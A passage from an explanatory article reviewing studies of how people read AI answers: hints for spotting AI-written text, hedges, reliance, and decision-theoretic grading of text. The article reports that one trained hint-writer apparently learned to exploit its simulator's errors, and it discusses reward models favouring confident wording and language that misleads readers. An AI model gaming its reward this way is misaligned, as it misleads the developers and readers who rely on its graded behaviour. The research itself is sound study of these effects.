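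Shu and colleagues didn't show any of the seven groups the verdict itself, to avoid anchoring readers to it. The experiment therefore can't show whether the hints help more than a plain statement that the text is probably AI-written. Someone who always followed the correctness-trained model's verdict would have been right about 85.6% of the time, far more often than HD-RL's readers were.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Participants could stop at any time, and the website didn't host all seven conditions at once, so some groups may have attracted different people. The simulator also predicted that HD-RL's readers would be right 71.2% of the time, but their raw accuracy was 63.7%. For the other three trained models, its predictions were no higher than the real accuracy. This suggests that HD-RL had learned to exploit some of the simulator's errors, although its readers still did much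 better than the other groups.

Shu and colleagues repeated the method on speeches from the US Congress, where readers had to guess the speaker's party. Readers guessed correctly 61.7% of the time with hints from a model trained with HD-RL on 11,615 choices, compared with 51.2% with hints from an untrained model that had seen examples and 50.7% with the speech alone. This test didn't include models trained on simulated choices, preferences or correct verdicts, so it confirms only the gain over simple prompting.

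### Why simulated choices fell short

For the group with 55.2% accuracy, Shu and colleagues trained a simulator on 21,263 choices that Qwen 3.6, instead of people, made on the same texts. They kept the rest of the method unchanged.

Qwen was right 76.4% of the time, while people with the same hints were right 51.3% of the time. Shu and colleagues suggest that Qwen already knew how to recognize AI writing. A reader with this ability doesn't need good hints and can ignore misleading ones, so its choices contain little information about which hints mislead people. The simulator trained on Qwen's choices had a log score of 0.15 on new texts, much better than the 0.57 for people's choices, but its hints were less useful, so a simulator that accurately predicts the reader it was trained on can still be a poor model of human readers.

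LACIE reduced this problem by hiding the answer from its listener. HD-RL can't do the same, because its reader has to see the text to judge it. Shu and colleagues could have asked Qwen to imitate a person with no special skill, but in the published prompt they only asked it to decide whether the author is an AI or a human. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this way of simulating readers than against simulated readers in general.

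Other studies have found similar gaps between models and people. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) examined business decisions such as how much stock to order, and found that language models reproduced the direction of people's biases but came closer to the optimal choices. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) examined a choice closer to LACIE's. It used published results from 50 people who had read the start of an AI answer, worded more or less confidently, and decided whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. The best open model tested with the paper's more controlled method misjudged the reliance rate by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Most of these open models were from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

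Training may not need accurate rates, because the reward only has to rank the better explanation above the worse one. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) makes this argument for simulated participants in studies of explanations. If people score higher with explanation A than with B, a simulation will preserve the order as long as its errors for A and B differ by less than the real gap in scores. For example, it can overestimate both scores by the same amount and still rank A above B.

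But the argument works best when the explanations are of clearly different types, as Kenny and colleagues assume. Reinforcement learning instead compares sets of hints that the same model has written in the same format. The real differences between these sets are probably small, so even modest errors in the simulation could reverse their ranking.

### What a choice reveals about belief

A choice shows only whether a reader's belief is above or below the threshold. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, explain that the payoffs determine the range of beliefs for which each action is best. With fewer actions to choose from, each response reveals less about the reader's belief.

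In the running example, the threshold at L = 1 is 50%. Readers of the plain style and the blanket hedge act on every answer and gain an average of 0.40. Readers of the graded style act on the stronger half and are indifferent about the weaker half, so they also gain an average of 0.40. Training on these payoffs would not favour any of the three styles, although the Brier score clearly separates them. At L = 3, only readers of the graded style gain anything, so training would favour that style.

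LACIE discards information in the same way. Its listener produces a probability for each response, but 0.67 and 0.99 both count as accepted, while 0.65 counts as rejected. The training therefore doesn't reward the model for raising the listener's probability from 0.67 to 0.99 when its answer is right.

Choices are also noisy. Suppose two sets of hints each lead exactly half of all readers to the right choice. If four people see each set, accuracy with the two sets will still differ by an average of 27 percentage points by chance. In the HD-RL data, with about four choices for each set, the average difference was 25 points. The simulator can learn from such data only because it combines thousands of texts.

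Collecting forecasts instead of choices can require fewer readers. If half of all readers choose "AI", about 100 choices are needed to estimate that share with a standard error of 5 percentage points. If readers' forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 points, 16 forecasts are enough to estimate the average belief equally well. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator (2022)* reports a similar reduction in training image classifiers, where probabilities from a few annotators could replace single labels from many. Forecasts are also noisy, since people round their numbers or find them hard to produce, but a careless forecast may still be close to the truth, while a careless click counts as a full vote for the wrong answer.

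### Which decision the training assumes

Training on choices also builds in one payoff function. HD-RL treats both kinds of error as equally bad, which puts the threshold at 50%. This may be reasonable for a curious reader of social media, but a teacher should demand much stronger evidence before accusing a student of using AI, because a false accusation can do serious harm. The 21,263 choices don't show who would have been confident enough to accuse a student. If the researchers had collected forecasts, they could have calculated the choices for any threshold. Hullman and colleagues recommend collecting beliefs with a proper scoring rule partly for this reason.

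People often don't act on the probabilities they report, although the calculation assumes they do. Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020), in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, showed 622 people charts of a fantasy sports team's predicted scores with and without a new player. Participants estimated how often the player would improve the score and decided whether to pay for the player, which was worthwhile if the chance of improvement was above 74%.

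Charts that show the possible scores as 20 dots gave the most accurate estimates, with an average error of 8.6 percentage points, compared with 12.4 for smooth curves. But the smooth curves were among the best charts for making unbiased choices, and many people who estimated the probability poorly still chose well. One explanation Kale and colleagues suggest is that people use different rules of thumb for the two tasks. A model trained on forecasts could therefore learn to write text that improves the estimates people report without improving their choices.

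Real choices seem the better training signal when a tool supports one repeated decision with known costs, such as whether to approve a transaction. Forecasts seem more suitable for a general chatbot, whose readers face many different decisions, because they don't tie the model to one decision threshold. Neither the LACIE nor the HD-RL experiments included a model trained on readers' forecasts, so the two signals haven't been compared directly on the same task.

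## What do people believe after reading an AI answer?

Developers can train a model on readers' forecasts or choices, but either way the model's grade depends on how people respond to its text. In most experiments, people trust AI answers too much and can barely tell the right ones from the wrong ones. Their trust also changes with an answer's length, its hedges and how it marks doubtful passages.

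### People's confidence and the model's own

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. For the exam questions, the model's confidence was the probability it assigned to its chosen option. For the trivia questions, it was the probability the model assigned to "true" when asked whether its answer was true.

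Participants read a question and the model's explanation of its answer, without seeing these numbers, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. In the first experiment, 122 people did this for 40 questions each. The table shows calibration error (ECE, lower is better) and AUROC (higher is better, and 0.5 is no better than guessing). The "matched" columns come from a second experiment, described below.

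| Model | ECE: model | ECE: people | ECE: people, matched wording | AUROC: model | AUROC: people | AUROC: people, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

For GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, people's calibration error was about twice the model's or more, mainly because people were overconfident. The difference was small for GPT-4o mini, which was somewhat underconfident. But for all three models, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

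Some of the overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues wanted a roughly even spread of model confidence, so they included more hard questions than usual. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of the 5,000 trivia questions they started with, but on only 63% of those that people saw. A reader whose confidence matched the model's accuracy on the full set would have been 22 points too confident on the selected questions. The choice of questions can't explain the result for PaLM 2, which was right on 51% of the full set and 50% of the selection. It also can't explain the low AUROC, because lowering everyone's confidence by the same amount would leave AUROC unchanged.

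People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better. For GPT-3.5, their AUROC was 0.60, compared with 0.58 for the others, and their calibration error was almost the same.

### Length and tone

In the second experiment, 179 people read explanations in nine styles. The model wrote that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and each version came in three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the median lengths were 115, 34 and about 9 words, and the shortest version was a bare statement.

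People were more confident in answers that were worded more confidently, and also in answers that were longer. The extra text didn't help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. AUROC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statements.

Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence by keeping only the ratings where the two happened to agree. For GPT-3.5, they kept "not sure" wording up to a model confidence of 65%, "somewhat sure" from 65% to 75%, and "sure" above 75%. Both calibration and AUROC improved for all three models.

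The improvement is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same ratings. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, people's ECE for GPT-3.5 was 0.203 and their AUROC was 0.65, still better than with the ordinary explanations. The prompts also asked the model to explain why it was unsure, which changed its arguments as well as its tone. One short "not sure" explanation ended by naming a different option as the correct answer. In a further experiment with 81 people, the models instead rewrote their original explanations in a more or less confident tone. The results were similar, so tone alone seems to produce much of the effect.

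Matching the wording made participants' beliefs more accurate, but not their answers. On the exam questions, participants also chose answers, and they picked the model's 82% of the time. When they picked a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. A reader who learns that an answer is doubtful still needs their own knowledge or another source to find a better one.

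### How readers interpret a hedge

It is hard to establish how confident even a single hedge sounds to readers. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* collected 50,000 crowdworker ratings of how confident hedged sentences sounded, five for each of 10,000 sentences. It then discarded every rating more than one standard deviation from the average given to sentences of that kind by the workers who had followed the instructions most carefully. This left 12,762 ratings, about a quarter. If everyone's ratings had followed the same bell curve as the careful workers', about two thirds would have remained.

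Some of the discarded ratings were clearly careless, such as 100% for a sentence that declined to answer. But the screening also removes people who read a hedge differently for good reasons. The paper says 30% and 70% are both reasonable interpretations of "I believe the answer is apple".

Using a model to simulate readers adds error. When GPT-5 put a number on the hedged sentences, its typical (root-mean-square) error was about 14 percentage points from the average human rating. A much smaller model trained on human ratings was off by about 7 points.

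A hedge can also mislead readers who understand it in the usual way. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compared the usual meaning of phrases with GPT-4o's accuracy when it used them. They took the usual meanings from older psychology studies, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. For GPT-4o, they gave each phrase the value that best predicted whether the model's answers to science questions were right.

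People take "very likely" to mean about 85%, but the fitted value for GPT-4o, which reflects how often its answers were right, was 36%. For "almost certain", the values were 92% and 68%. Duan and colleagues describe this as a difference in how people and models express uncertainty, but accuracy doesn't show how GPT-4o would interpret these phrases in someone else's text. The exact values also look unreliable. "Likely" got 0%, and "very likely", "can" and "reasonable to assume" all got exactly 35.5%, which suggests that the researchers had few examples of each phrase.

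Readers can also take the absence of a hedge as a sign of confidence. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people questions about obscure capital cities, each with only the beginning of an AI's answer, such as "I'm certain it's...". Participants decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on answers with confident beginnings nearly 90% of the time, and on those with plain beginnings, such as "The answer is...", just as often. They chose to look up about 90% of the hedged answers. A model that hedges only when asked to will therefore sound confident most of the time.

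Training on people's preferences may make this worse. Zhou and colleagues examined a reward model, a program trained on people's choices between texts to score a model's output during training. Its average score was 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for confident ones and −1.86 for hedged ones. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that the same kind of training could explain why models write long, persuasive explanations.

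### How a few errors change later trust

Readers also learn from experience. In three further experiments with 25 people each, Zhou and colleagues had participants play 50 rounds and told them after each round whether they had chosen well. Participants earned 1 point for relying on a right answer, lost 1 point for relying on a wrong one, and earned nothing for looking the answer up.

When the AI was confident only about right answers and hedged only wrong ones, people made the right choice in 97% of rounds. In the second experiment, the AI gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds, and after that its wording was perfectly reliable. People chose correctly in 76% of the early rounds and only 86% of the later ones. In the third experiment, the AI instead hedged five right answers, and people chose correctly in 66% of the early rounds and 98% of the later ones.

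Five confident errors therefore had a lasting effect, while five unnecessary hedges did not. Zhou and colleagues describe the early behaviour in the second experiment as overreliance, because people relied on 81% of the confident answers when only 66% were right. But under the points system, relying on an answer was the better choice whenever it was more than 50% likely to be right, so the best strategy for someone who couldn't tell which confident answers were wrong was to rely on all of them. The samples were also small, and the researchers removed the worst-performing fifth of participants to exclude people who weren't trying.

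### When a hedge leads people to check

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 404 people answered eight yes/no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Three groups also saw answers from an AI search engine, adapted from real Copilot answers. Four of the eight answers were wrong. In two of these three groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either personal ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

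| Group | Same answer as the AI | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with personal hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Compared with unhedged answers, the personal hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy. The impersonal hedges had smaller, nonsignificant effects. But the two hedged groups didn't differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy, so these results don't establish that the personal form works better. The difference in agreement between unhedged and hedged answers was larger within the group that saw impersonal hedges (84.7% and 70.9%) than within the group that saw personal hedges (79.5% and 73.4%).

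The hedges appeared at random, so they contained no information about which answers were wrong. If people had simply agreed less often, without any other source of information, their accuracy wouldn't have changed. Suppose they accept a share a of the answers, regardless of whether the answers are right. The AI is right half the time, so their accuracy on yes/no questions is

0.5a + 0.5(1 − a) = 50%

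for any value of a. The gain must therefore have come from what people already knew or looked up. In the group with personal hedges, people reported doing their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

Random hedges help when the AI is often wrong and people can easily check its answers. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people couldn't check, the same drop in agreement, from 80.9% to 74.8%, would have lowered their accuracy from about 75% to 70%.

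Seeing hedges on some answers may also have made people more careful with the rest. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the personal-hedge group were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge. This analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

When the AI hedged, most participants thought it had failed to find or understand the information, but a few thought it was avoiding liability or trying to seem more human. Readers like those few have less reason to check the answer, because they don't take a hedge as a sign that it might be wrong.

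### Marking parts of an answer

An AI can mark the doubtful parts of a long answer instead of giving one warning for the whole text. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested this with 192 people and eight medical questions, again with half of the AI's answers wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. Each of the others saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on individual words.

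Marking words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Marking steps left agreement about the same but reduced checking. With steps marked, people clicked on a source in 31.8% of cases, compared with 55.7% without marks, and searched the web in 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They seem to have used the diagram as a substitute for checking. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups and did not differ significantly.

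The groups saw different displays as well as different levels of detail. One saw a bar, another a diagram and the third coloured text. The numbers behind them also measured different things. The shading of the text showed how likely the model had been to choose each word, which can be low for a true statement with many possible phrasings. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that each level needs its own method and display in practice, but because these all changed together, it is impossible to tell which difference affected people's behaviour. They also didn't calibrate the scores, so better ones might have helped accuracy.

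In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) first watched 12 people mark doubtful passages in biographies and explanations written by a language model. Participants marked single words, whole paragraphs and connections between facts. One participant noticed that a text described an object as observed in 1054 but first detected in 1968. Each statement can look plausible alone, so a grader who asks readers about one claim at a time could miss this kind of doubt.

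Participants who knew something about a topic doubted passages that conflicted with what they knew, while those who knew nothing about it often felt unsure about the whole text. Very precise details made some participants suspicious, although other readers might find them convincing.

Mei and colleagues then built a system that picks out the passages most worth checking, explains the concern and suggests what to do. In a test with 18 people, it made checking more efficient and less demanding than confidence marks alone. This result and the experiment on marked steps suggest that readers of long answers benefit more from help with checking than from additional scores.

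### One text, several grades

These differences between readers can change a text's grade considerably. In the running example, the graded style gets a Brier score of 0.17 if readers interpret its wording as intended. The table shows how the same 100 answers score with three other readers.

| Reader | Belief in the stronger half | Belief in the weaker half | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interprets the hedges as intended | 90% | 50% | 0.17 |
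| Takes every hedge to mean 20 points less | 70% | 30% | 0.21 |
| Ignores the hedges | 95% | 95% | 0.2725 |
| Looks up every answer in the weaker half | 90% | 0% or 100% | 0.045 |

This text scores the same as the plain style when the reader ignores the hedges. A reader who already knows all the answers would score a perfect 0 with any style, so a test on that reader couldn't distinguish between the styles. A reader-based grade therefore means little unless the study reports what its readers already knew and whether they could check the answers.

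The description should include the people the researchers excluded. Kim and colleagues excluded 252 of 656 responses, and Villavicencio and colleagues excluded 83 of 275 people. Excluding careless participants makes the data cleaner, but the grade then comes from more attentive readers than many AI answers will have.

Most of these experiments deliberately used questions that participants couldn't answer by themselves, so the results may not apply to clinicians who compare an answer with their own judgement. They also may not apply to simulated readers, which the HD-RL experiment showed can know far more than people do.

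The rules on checking also differed. Steyvers and colleagues told participants not to look up the trivia answers, while Kim and colleagues let them use any source. In the game by Zhou and colleagues, players could look things up without losing time or points, so they may have done it more readily than they would in daily life. Reliance rates from these three studies are therefore not directly comparable.

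Recording whether people check sources is better than asking them. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study reported using the linked sources for 64% to 72% of the questions, depending on the group, but clicked on a link for only 31% to 35%. Some had only read the titles of the links.

A reader's trust also changes as AI becomes more familiar. Many participants in the 2026 study by Villavicencio and colleagues checked answers even without uncertainty marks, and some explained that AI had given them wrong information before. Steyvers and colleagues tested models that are now several generations old, on people who had probably used AI less, so the calibration errors they found may no longer describe how people read the answers of current models.

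## Is a bad decision due to the wording or to the information?

When someone decides badly after reading an AI answer, the text may have lacked the information the decision needed, or the reader may have missed or misused information that was there. Payoffs alone don't distinguish these cases. In the running example at L = 3, a reader who acts on every answer averages −0.20 with all three styles, even though only the graded style marks the weaker answers.

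Value-of-information analysis compares three average payoffs:

- The baseline is the best payoff a person could get without the text.
- The rational benchmark is the payoff of an ideal reader, who knows how often each kind of wording goes with a right answer and then chooses the best action.
- The behavioural payoff is what real readers get.

The value of information is the benchmark minus the baseline, and it measures what the text is worth for this decision. Readers lose some of the benchmark payoff in reading the text and acting on it, and this loss is the benchmark minus the behavioural payoff.

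In the running example, a person without the text has no answer to act on, so the baseline is 0. The ideal reader of the graded style acts only on the stronger half of the answers. Acting on these answers earns an average of 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.60 each, or 0.30 when averaged over all 100, so the text is worth 0.30. A reader who acts on everything gets 0.50 less than the ideal reader. With the plain style or the blanket hedge, even the ideal reader can do no better than act on nothing and get 0.

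The three styles give the same answers and differ only in their hedges, but the benchmark is 0 for two of them and 0.30 for the third. This is because wording counts as information when it varies with the chance that an answer is right.

The ideal reader, however, doesn't rely on the usual meanings of words. Suppose the graded style used "doubtful" for its stronger answers and "certain" for its weaker ones. An ideal reader who knew this pattern would still earn 0.30, while someone who took the words at face value would act on the weaker half and average −0.50. Such wording doesn't change the benchmark and affects only the second gap.

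### Losses in reading and losses in acting

The method comes from research on charts. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a decision about whether to salt a parking lot. The decision-maker loses 10 points for salting needlessly and 100 for failing to salt before a freeze. The forecast is always centred on 5°C, but its uncertainty varies, so the chance of freezing is 0.62%, 4.78%, 10.56% or 15.87%, each equally often.

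Someone who never sees the forecast should never salt, and loses 7.96 points on average. An ideal reader of a chart that shows the uncertainty salts in the two riskier cases and loses 5.69, so the chart is worth 2.27 points. A chart that shows only the central temperature is worth nothing, because that temperature never changes. Wu and colleagues also use the calculation to check incentives before an experiment. If participants get a dollar per decision plus or minus a cent per point, reading the chart raises expected pay from 92.0 to 94.3 cents, which gives them little reason to look at it.

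To find out where real readers lose points, Wu and colleagues imagine an ideal agent who sees only the readers' responses and knows how often each response goes with each outcome. This agent's payoff, the calibrated behavioural score, divides the shortfall in two:

belief loss = benchmark − calibrated score

optimization loss = calibrated score − behavioural payoff.

Belief loss occurs when the reader's responses don't reflect differences between cases, and optimization loss occurs when the responses reflect those differences but the reader still makes the wrong choice. The names are a little misleading, because if a reader ranks the answers correctly but is overconfident about all of them, the error counts entirely as optimization loss.

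How the loss divides between belief and optimization depends on what the grader asks. The reader who acts on every answer gives the same response each time, so an agent who sees only those responses can do no better than 0. That makes the belief loss 0.30 and the optimization loss 0.20. If the grader also asks for probabilities, the reader might report 95% for the stronger answers and 80% for the weaker ones. Both are above the 75% threshold, so the reader still acts on every answer. But an agent who saw these reports could distinguish the stronger answers from the weaker ones and earn 0.30, so the belief loss would be 0 and the optimization loss 0.50. Wu and colleagues therefore suggest offering more actions or asking for beliefs directly.

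In a fantasy sports experiment by Kale and colleagues, the best charts for estimating probabilities were not always the best for making decisions. A reanalysis found that ignoring the charts would have earned 1.57 million pretend dollars per decision, and ideal use of them 1.77 million. People's choices came fairly close to the ideal. Choices calculated from their reported probabilities earned less, but correcting those reports recovered much of the loss. People seem to have got the information from the charts but struggled to express it as the particular probability the researchers asked for.

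An impressive result can also look ordinary when compared with the baseline. In a 2018 study of bus-arrival displays, Fernandes and colleagues reported that about 80% of decisions made with the best display earned at least 90% of the optimal payoff. Wu and colleagues calculated that a person who ignored the display and always left at the same well-chosen time would have averaged 90% to 96% of the optimal payoff, depending on the scenario.

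### What participants need to know

Hullman and colleagues argue that researchers can call decisions flawed only if participants had enough information to work out the best one, so a payoff below the benchmark doesn't by itself prove that the reader made a mistake. Researchers must specify the possible states of the world, how likely each is before the participant reads the text, how the text relates to those states, the available actions and the payoffs. They must also convey enough of this to participants, for example by showing them practice cases with the outcomes.

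Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 of which concluded that people's decisions were flawed in some way. Only 10 of those 39 had even one condition that gave participants enough information to identify the best decision.

Suppose the participants in the running example never learn the value of L. Someone who acts on every answer may be assuming that an error loses as much as a success gains, and under that assumption no other strategy would do better. The same person looks reckless when scored at L = 3. Participants may also guess different values of L, in which case they are solving different problems.

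Hullman and colleagues also recommend judging a choice by its expected payoff instead of its outcome. A person who takes an umbrella because rain is likely has chosen well even if the day stays dry. Likewise, a reader who acts on an answer given with 90% confidence hasn't misread the text if the answer turns out to be wrong.

Wu and colleagues are less strict about participants who don't know the prior probabilities. They still calculate the benchmark, and they count the effect of this missing knowledge as part of the optimization loss. The two positions are compatible if the aim is to grade the text. People who use a chatbot rarely know how often it is right, and this does make their decisions worse, but it would be unfair to blame their reasoning for the whole loss.

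### Accepting advice in the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, apply the method to people who can follow an AI's recommendation or their own judgement. Their baseline is the better of always following the AI and always following the person. The benchmark is an ideal decision maker who chooses between the AI and the person in each case.

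Guo and colleagues divide the shortfall differently from Wu and colleagues. They separate reliance loss, which comes from accepting too much or too little advice overall, from discrimination loss, which comes from accepting it in the wrong cases. To do this, they calculate the best payoff anyone could get while accepting advice as often as the real person did.

The table applies this to the graded style at L = 3, where the alternative to accepting an answer is doing nothing.

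| Reader accepts | Average payoff | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stronger half | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| No answers | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Every answer | −0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| A random half | −0.10 | 0 | 0.40 |
| The weaker half | −0.50 | 0 | 0.80 |

A general warning to trust the AI less could help the reader who accepts every answer. It wouldn't fix the problem for the reader who accepts a random half of the answers, because that reader needs to know which ones are weak.

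This distinction changed the interpretation of a well-known experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. Bansal and colleagues, who ran the experiment, suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people accepted too much advice, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions.

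A second reanalysis covered a study by Lai and Tan on detecting fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than people at this task that always following it would have beaten almost every group of participants. Even an ideal combination of the two would have been only slightly better than the AI alone, so no way of presenting the advice could have made the team much better than the AI.

The benchmark is hard to estimate for free text because almost every answer is worded differently. If the 100 answers in the running example have 100 different wordings, a naive calculation lets the ideal reader learn from the data whether each answer is right. This reader would act on exactly the 70 right answers and earn 0.70, which is far too high for the benchmark.

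Guo and colleagues treat such a figure as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they group similar cases, find the best action for each group, and test it on held-out cases. In the example, sorting the texts into a stronger and a weaker group gives a lower bound of 0.30. Guo and colleagues use the upper bound for their main results and confirm their conclusions with the lower bound. Anyone grading AI text should report both, because an inflated benchmark makes readers look worse than they are.

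### What readers already know

A text can contain valuable information that the reader already has. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, measure only the extra value:

extra value = benchmark with the person's own decisions and the AI's output − benchmark with the person's own decisions alone.

They assume that whatever a person knows and uses will show up in the person's decisions.

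To test the measure, researchers had 421 people estimate house prices, first alone and then with one of two AI models. The models were almost equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. One had more information to add because it used two features that the researchers had disguised so that people couldn't interpret them. That model reduced people's error by 6.24 percentage points, only slightly more than the other's 5.96. When the display also highlighted the features that contributed information people lacked, the reductions were 6.94 and 5.31 points, so the extra information helped much more when people could see where it came from.

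The same paper reanalyses an experiment on detecting fake videos. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value available from all the information, and people's own judgements about 15%. When people saw the predictions, their decisions contained only about 30%, so more than half of the value in the predictions was lost.

Readers can also count the same evidence twice. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) describe a disease that affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI each detect it 70% of the time and give a false alarm for 1% of healthy patients. One positive verdict raises the chance of disease to 6.5%, and a second, independent one raises it to 83.1%. But if the AI and the doctor rely on the same test result, the chance stays at 6.5% when both say the patient has the disease. A doctor who treats the two verdicts as independent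 would then be badly overconfident, even if the AI's note described its evidence accurately.

Amin and colleagues prove that, for squared error and log loss,

benefit of the AI = its extra value to an ideal user − the cost of misusing it.

If the cost is larger, the AI makes the person worse off. They then study people who understand how accurate each source is but overlook the shared evidence. In this model, precision is the inverse of variance, and λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The person's expected squared error is

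1/T + 2λa/T²,

where a is the precision of the AI's evidence and T is the total precision of the prior, the person's evidence and the AI's evidence.

Suppose the prior and the person's evidence each have a precision of 1. Without the AI, the person's expected error is 0.50. A weak AI with a precision of 0.5 lowers this to 0.43 if the person already knows 20% of its evidence, but raises it to 0.53 if they know 80%. In general, double counting can make a weak AI harmful only when the person already knows more than half of its evidence. An ideal user would never do worse with the AI than without it.

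This is a mathematical model, not a measurement of real readers, but it describes a plausible risk for a doctor whose AI assistant repeats the doctor's own notes in confident language. Tests in which readers are told to ignore what they know, like the one by Band and colleagues, can't detect this risk.

### Can wording alone change a decision?

An ideal reader gains nothing from a new presentation of information they already have. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove this for explanations of AI predictions. If a program produces the explanation only from the case and the prediction, an ideal agent who has both learns nothing from it, so any benefit to people must come from how they process information.

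In a reanalysis of the hotel-review study, highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7. The random highlights contained no information about the reviews. They may have worked by making people follow the AI more often, which helped because the AI was better at the task than they were.

Presentation can presumably do harm in the same way. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) use the term "rhetorical misalignment" for cases where an AI's language leads people to a lower payoff than they could have reached with the same information. Their paper, *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, looks for this in medical decisions.

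The researchers recruited 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. Participants each answered about six questions, drawn from 363 sample questions for the US medical licensing exam, and said how confident they were. They then read an analysis by one of eight language models and could change their answer. After seeing the correct answer, they explained any change.

Over 939 responses, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. Averaged over the eight models, people changed their answer 27.58% of the time, and 2.81% of responses went from right to wrong. The table shows these results by model, next to results from a simulation described below. The last two rows are versions of one small model, one trained only on example answers and the other also trained on preferences.

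| Model that wrote the text | Model's accuracy | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Simulated "rational" reader's accuracy | Simulated "biased" reader's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.4% | 20.0% | 0.0% | 93.6% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 86.7% | 25.6% | 2.4% | 92.3% | 91.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 85.1% | 22.2% | 3.7% | 89.2% | 89.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 20.0% | 1.2% | 86.2% | 85.9% |
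| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.8% | 14.7% | 2.7% | 85.1% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1% | 10.7% | 2.7% | 80.1% | 74.0% |
| Tülu 3 8B, with preferences | 50.6% | 10.1% | 3.2% | 74.9% | 72.1% |
| Tülu 3 8B, examples only | 50.0% | 15.1% | 6.6% | 76.8% | 71.0% |

The human results don't isolate the effect of wording. Each model wrote its own analysis, so facts, reasoning and recommended answers varied along with the language. The most accurate model caused no harmful changes, and the least accurate caused the most. Participants who started with the right answer abandoned it in 10.3% of cases when the model was wrong and in 5.6% when it was right.

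The 5.6% figure is more interesting because the AI agreed with the participant in those cases. Persuasive language could explain it, but so could a false or distracting claim in the analysis. Some people may also change an answer just because they get a second chance, and the study had no control group that reconsidered its answers without AI text.

Cheng and colleagues classified 58.9% of participants' coded explanations as authority bias, meaning that people deferred to the AI as an expert source. But deferring was often sensible. The models were right in 65.0% of the trials, so a participant who always adopted the model's answer would have done better than the 57.5% that people achieved. People therefore fell short of the baseline that Guo and colleagues use for AI advice. The published procedure doesn't mention telling participants how often each model was right, which they would have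 needed to know to decide how far to defer.

In another case, a participant had correctly judged that a patient with earwax but good hearing had no problem. The AI wrote that the earwax might be contributing to undiagnosed hearing loss, and the participant switched to a wrong answer. Cheng and colleagues see this as consistent with loss aversion. But the AI had raised a new medical possibility, so it changed the content as well as the framing.

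Even the paper's opening example changes the facts. It presents "70% of patients improve" and "30% of patients experience adverse effects" as two descriptions of the same data, but a patient who doesn't improve hasn't necessarily suffered an adverse effect.

### The simulated test

Cheng and colleagues ran a simulation that held the information fixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro analysed every question, and language models split its analyses into single claims and rewrote them in neutral language. Each of the eight models then wrote a text from the same claims. DeepSeek-V3.1 read the texts in two roles, prompted either to apply Bayesian reasoning or to show six common biases, such as anchoring and overconfidence.

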